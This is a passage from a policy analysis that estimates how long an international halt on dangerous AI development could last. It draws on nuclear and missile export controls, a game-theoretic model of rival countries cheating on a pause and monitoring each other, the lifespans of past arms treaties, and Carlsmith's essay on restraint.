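Khan's centrifuge plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also lacked its designers' unwritten knowledge, such as why they had chosen particular materials. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves. That suggests a four-year delay, if Pakistan could have built the simple version as quickly as those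 countries.

The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted it.

North Korea chose a superior Pakistani centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. MIT News reported evidence that domestic production had let it get around export restrictions. But its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner. Pakistan eventually got its bomb, after a delay that came mostly from a poor choice of design, which a better-informed buyer could avoid.

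### States that could have built a bomb

Most of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome has little to do with denied technology. Of the 21 countries in Bleek's data that explored nuclear weapons without acquiring them, 14 never launched a programme. Kemp found that most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb.

Sweden planned to acquire nuclear weapons early in the Cold War but was leading disarmament efforts by the 1960s, as Jonter (2019) recounts in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the states often said to have been able to build a bomb but chosen not to. Montgomery attributes several such decisions, including those of Japan and Switzerland, to the lack of a strong motive.

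Kemp thinks most of these states valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb. Hymans adds that nuclear weapons are useless for almost all military purposes, so a state loses little by giving them up.

States' own restraint is hard to separate completely from the effect of controls. Mattiacci and Jones find that states with the technical capacity to build a bomb are more likely to pursue and acquire one. Controls may therefore have reduced the number of states that wanted weapons by keeping some from developing that capacity.

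This history is more encouraging about agreements than about chip controls. States that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to for decades, but those weapons had no commercial use. Advanced AI is valuable to companies and governments long before it becomes dangerous, so they would be more tempted to continue. But leaders who believed that superintelligence would destroy their own country too would have a stronger reason to stop.

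### Computers, rockets and nerve gas

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that there was always pressure to dilute the list of restricted goods, although NATO members generally observed it.

Soviet-bloc factories were producing copies of IBM's System/360 computers by the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals in 1965. That gap is a rough measure of the delay, but CoCom's export controls were only one cause, since Soviet industry also struggled to manufacture reliable electronics.

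The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987, restricts exports of missiles and their parts. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia backed out of an agreement to give India the technology for cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled fuel. India first successfully flew an engine of its own in 2014, 21 years later. Some of that delay may reflect a lack of urgency, because Russia still sold India finished engines.

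The refusal did little to limit India's missiles, which don't need such engines. India had already tested a long-range ballistic missile in 1989. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 30 years after the regime began. A control can therefore delay one technology for decades while a determined state reaches the same military goal by another route.

A group without a state can make nerve gas. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began work on chemical weapons in 1993, then used sarin to kill people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and trained chemists, but its attempt to produce sarin by the tonne failed.

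The international ban on chemical weapons was not yet in force, so this case shows how hard sarin is to make rather than how well the ban works. A small group would be in a similar position once a dangerous training run needs only a few chips. A determined group could then succeed within a year or two, and controls on large facilities would no longer stop it.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

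Four features largely determine how long a technology control can last. AI compares poorly with nuclear weapons on most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the cost of the scarce input | One large fall, then slow change | Ingredients were never very scarce | About 3× to 10× a year without research limits |
| Copying of the finished product | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new ingredients | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |
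| Visibility of production | High for early plants, low for small centrifuge plants | Low for small batches | High for large data centres, low for 16 chips |
| Effect of one violation | The regime survives | The regime survives | The halt could end |

The holding time depends most on how much of the scarce input is needed. In a 1960 study, Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a plant of the older type. If the older plant needed 100 to 1,000 megawatts, the power needed for enrichment fell by a factor of 25 to 250 in 15 years. The plants differed in output, so this comparison is rough, but it implies an improvement of about 1.24× to 1.45× a year. At that pace, the small actor in the worked example would need 23 to 40 years to close its 5,000-fold gap, instead of 7.8 years at 3× a year.

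The cost of enrichment also began to fall more slowly. In 1999 the main American enrichment company abandoned the country's own laser enrichment programme after 27 years and more than $2 billion, as Acton describes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. It was also working on another laser process with an Australian firm, but in 2003 it decided this was too expensive to commercialise and turned to centrifuges. Nuclear controls could last for decades partly because no successor to the centrifuge arrived. A halt on AI development would need restrictions on research to keep progress similarly slow.

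Copying also weakens the comparison with nuclear technology. Khan's customers had blueprints and parts but still had to learn how to build and run centrifuges, whereas a stolen AI model already contains the skills it gained in training. Montgomery expects AI and other new technologies to have little effect on the nuclear balance, because states find them hard to adopt and other governments respond. Allison and Herzog doubt that the older pattern will continue, because commercial AI spreads quickly, many countries already have people who can use it, and it can supply some of the unwritten knowledge that earlier projects lacked.

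Large data centres compare well with enrichment plants on visibility, but nuclear inspectors had far more time to find a covert programme. Iraq hid most of its programme for about ten years, and Iran's centrifuge programme stayed largely secret until 2002. Neither country had produced a bomb when outsiders discovered its programme. A covert AI project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under ten months, so a detection failure as long as those in Iraq and Iran would cause a halt to fail.

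Nuclear controls also improved after each failure. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to wider inspection powers, and the exposure of Khan's network led to better tracking of trade. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has tended to advance in bursts after crises. Governments could learn this way because one new nuclear state did not end the effort to stop others. If the first violation of an AI halt produced superintelligence, they might have no chance to learn from it.

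### The range of years

The measurable cases suggest delays of a few years to a few decades.

| Case | What the figure measures | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's centrifuge | Extra time compared with simple designs developed elsewhere | 4 |
| Soviet mainframe computers | Lag behind IBM | About 7 |
| Nuclear projects since 1970 | Extra time compared with earlier projects, successes only | About 10 |
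| Basic centrifuges | From the first known refusal until the barrier disappeared | 16 to 35 |
| India's cryogenic engine | From the blocked transfer to a successful flight | 21 |

None of these figures isolates the effect of controls. States that wanted the technology and eventually got it were delayed by roughly 5 to 20 years, partly because of bad management or weak industry. The longer delays involved physical equipment that each state had to learn to build. A halt on AI would probably hold for a period near the lower end of that range, or below it, if algorithms kept improving 3× to 10× a year, because a violator would need less equipment each year.

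Selection bias affects these figures in both directions. They leave out states that gave up because controls made the task look hopeless, which makes controls look weaker than they were. They also leave out undiscovered programmes, which makes detection look better than it was. This section includes the computer and rocket cases because their dates are easy to compare, and they may not be typical of the thousands of items that governments have restricted.

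The 17-year average for later nuclear projects also rests on only three successes. If each project had the same chance of success every year, those three would be consistent with a true average anywhere from 7 to 82 years, even before accounting for the projects that failed. The later projects were also not independent, since Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used designs that passed through Khan's network.

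## How long governments would keep to the agreement

A halt can end because a participating government leaves or cheats, even if small actors are still years away from a dangerous training run. How soon that happens depends on what governments stand to gain and how quickly they would notice a violation. Evidence comes from a 2026 economic model of a pause between two rivals and from the lifespans of past arms agreements.

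### Gan's model of two rival countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI leader and a follower six months behind. The two agree to pause for 36 months when the leader reaches the Automated Coder stage. Both stop capabilities research but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

If the follower secretly resumes, it advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

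The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already developed. It closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's example, *δ* is 10.6 percent, and diffusion at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it started only six months behind.

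The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap sooner. After 24 months of full compliance, catching up takes 5.74 months. This halves the leader's response window, the time it has to act on a violation, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

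Gan then asks whether the countries would still want the agreement. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These figures combine assumed values for survival and for control of advanced AI with assumed costs and risks. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

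Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). After a discovery, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

where 0.383 is ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)). A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

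Monitoring also has to be worth its cost, which Gan sets at 27 × *m* for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
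|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0, than bear the burden of deterrence.

Deterrence protects only weakly in this model. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for even at the start.

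### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

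Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. With cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit at 31.8 months, because after that the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

The more alike the two countries are, the sooner cooperation ends. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China has far more than that, about 11 percent, if the American advantage is nine to one, as estimated earlier. Under Gan's square-root rule, China would then do research a third as fast as the United States. That speed falls between those in two of Gan's other cases, in which cooperation ends at month 8 and month 2.5.

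Gan describes the calibration behind these dates as illustrative and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence to guide them, so the dates are not forecasts. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, even though the leader's compute grows too. If that response time shrinks as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

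The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the example, however, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader but still loses the race to AI that surpasses top human experts, even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. A breakout is therefore worth the risk only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to gain a military advantage.

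A higher risk of catastrophe can make the agreement harder to keep. Gan takes the speed of AI progress from a scenario in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather accept a rival's breakout than join such a race, so its threat to restart development is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

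Freezing chip production would stop the growth that makes the catch-up time change. With the example's other settings unchanged, catching up would take about 15 months throughout the pause. An agreement worth keeping at the start would then remain worth keeping unless the payoffs or the cost of monitoring changed.

Plan A's five-year pause has no such freeze. In its scenario, compute roughly doubles each year from 2033 to 2040, which is half the exponential rate that Gan assumes. Solving Gan's equations with this slower growth moves the end of cooperation to roughly three to three and a half years, still short of the planned five. The comparison is rough because Plan A pauses at a more advanced stage of AI.

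### How long arms agreements have lasted

Several past agreements put similar demands on rivals, and most of them ended when a government decided it would be better off outside.

| Agreement | Years in effect | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | 29.7 years | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31.2 years | The United States withdrew |
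| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994–2002 | About 8 years | The deal broke down |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–2018 | About 3 years | The United States withdrew |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 years | The treaty expired after Russia suspended it in 2023 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Over 56 years | Still in force, though North Korea left in 2003 |

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and was meant to last indefinitely. President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the United States from building the defences he wanted against terrorists and hostile smaller states. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, Bush had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any. The United States left six months after announcing its decision. A government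 could likewise leave an AI halt because it had found a new use for the restricted technology, even if nobody had cheated.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. In 2014 the US State Department concluded that Russia had developed a prohibited cruise missile, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Das Ende des INF-Vertrags*. Russia denied it. The treaty remained in force for another five years, until August 2019, by the US Department of Defense's dates. In Gan's example, a response that took more than seven months would often come too late. A treaty can therefore remain in force long after it has stopped restraining its members.

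The Agreed Framework offered North Korea two nuclear power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The agreement broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The Iran deal traded limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. The Trump administration left the deal three years after the Obama administration agreed to it.

Neither of these deals went through the US Senate as a treaty. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that formal American treaties outlast executive agreements, probably because Senate approval makes leaving politically harder. A president could set up a halt more quickly without the Senate, but the next president might find it easier to abandon.

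New START, which capped deployed nuclear warheads, stayed in force for as long as its text allowed. But according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired, and the United States did not respond when Russia offered to observe the limits for another year.

### The yearly risk of collapse

Converting the agreements' lifespans to a yearly risk of collapse makes them easier to compare with the other estimates. The six agreements were in effect for about 144 years in total, and four collapsed, a rate of 2.8 percent a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for much of that time, and it was easy for most members to keep because few of them wanted nuclear weapons. Excluding it and counting Russia's suspension of New START as a collapse gives five failures in 84 years, or 6 percent a year. With only five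 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 14 percent.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Time until half have collapsed | Share surviving 10 years | Share surviving 20 years | Share surviving 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 22.8 years | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 percent | 13.5 years | 60% | 36% | 20% |
| 10 percent | 6.6 years | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The AI Futures Project's own estimate for Plan A also works out at about 6 percent a year.

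In the worked example, a halt that slows research to a quarter of the 3× pace would hold for 31 years against a small actor on technical grounds. If governments had a 5 percent chance of abandoning the agreement each year, only a fifth of such agreements would last that long, and the average halt would end after 15.5 years. Political risk matters less if algorithms improve quickly. At the same yearly risk, a halt that would hold for 7.8 years on technical grounds has a 67 percent chance of surviving that long, and would last 6.4 years on average.

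Agreements in a broader sample appear more durable. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, examines 29 nuclear arms agreements that entered into force and finds that most lasted more than 24 years. But Budlong counts an agreement as continuing if another replaced it, and includes voluntary export-control groups that have no means of checking compliance. The sample leaves out both the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal.

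Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no system of verification, and Budlong finds that these tended to last longer. The study does not establish a cause, but one explanation is that governments see little reason to leave agreements that require little of them. A compute halt would need constant inspections and would restrict a valuable industry, so the shorter-lived agreements are probably the better guide to how long it would last.

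Governments also rarely agree to intrusive inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control treaties and finds that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If a halt collapsed, governments might need many years to negotiate another.

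### Reasons to stay in or leave

Gan's model assumes that each country would gain from breaking out if nobody responded. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) questions whether this holds for superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the earlier report on the brain's computing power, now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the first builds superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The first country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

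Gan's model assumes that a single country's breakout carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk exceeded 34 percent, a country would do worse by cheating than by cooperating, even if nobody noticed. The countries would then need no monitoring to deter each other, and they would still have no reason to cheat as compute grew.

How long a halt lasts may therefore depend heavily on what leaders believe about the risk. Carlsmith warns that a leader who doubts the danger may race regardless of what others do, and lists changes in political leadership among the reasons restraint would be hard to sustain for several decades. Over 20 years, the United States would hold five presidential elections, and one winner who thought the danger was exaggerated could end the agreement.

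Governments would find it especially hard to trust each other over research on algorithms, which is harder to check than data centres. Carlsmith expects each government to suspect the others of running a secret research programme and to start its own in response, even if all of them would prefer a ban that worked. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme for years despite having joined it. A freeze on chip production would not remove the suspicion that others are doing secret research.

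Carlsmith estimates how long such a programme would take to catch up with a paused leader if better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months. It would take a little over two years with 10 percent of the leader's compute, and about four and a half years with 1 percent.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially for "decently longer". Limits on research are hard to verify, which is a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades. Carlsmith's estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and it allows more time than Gan's main example.

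Members would also have to agree on when development could resume. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt that has no plan for approving safe progress. But reviewers would need to see a country's most sensitive methods to judge whether its next system was safe. If some reviewers worked for a rival, those methods could leak to secret projects and shorten the halt. Sharing everything openly would avoid disputes over access, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms and might refuse.

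The case for staying in the agreement also weakens if safety research stops producing results. During each year of delay, people die whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and civilisation remains exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects safety research to exceed that threshold easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades.
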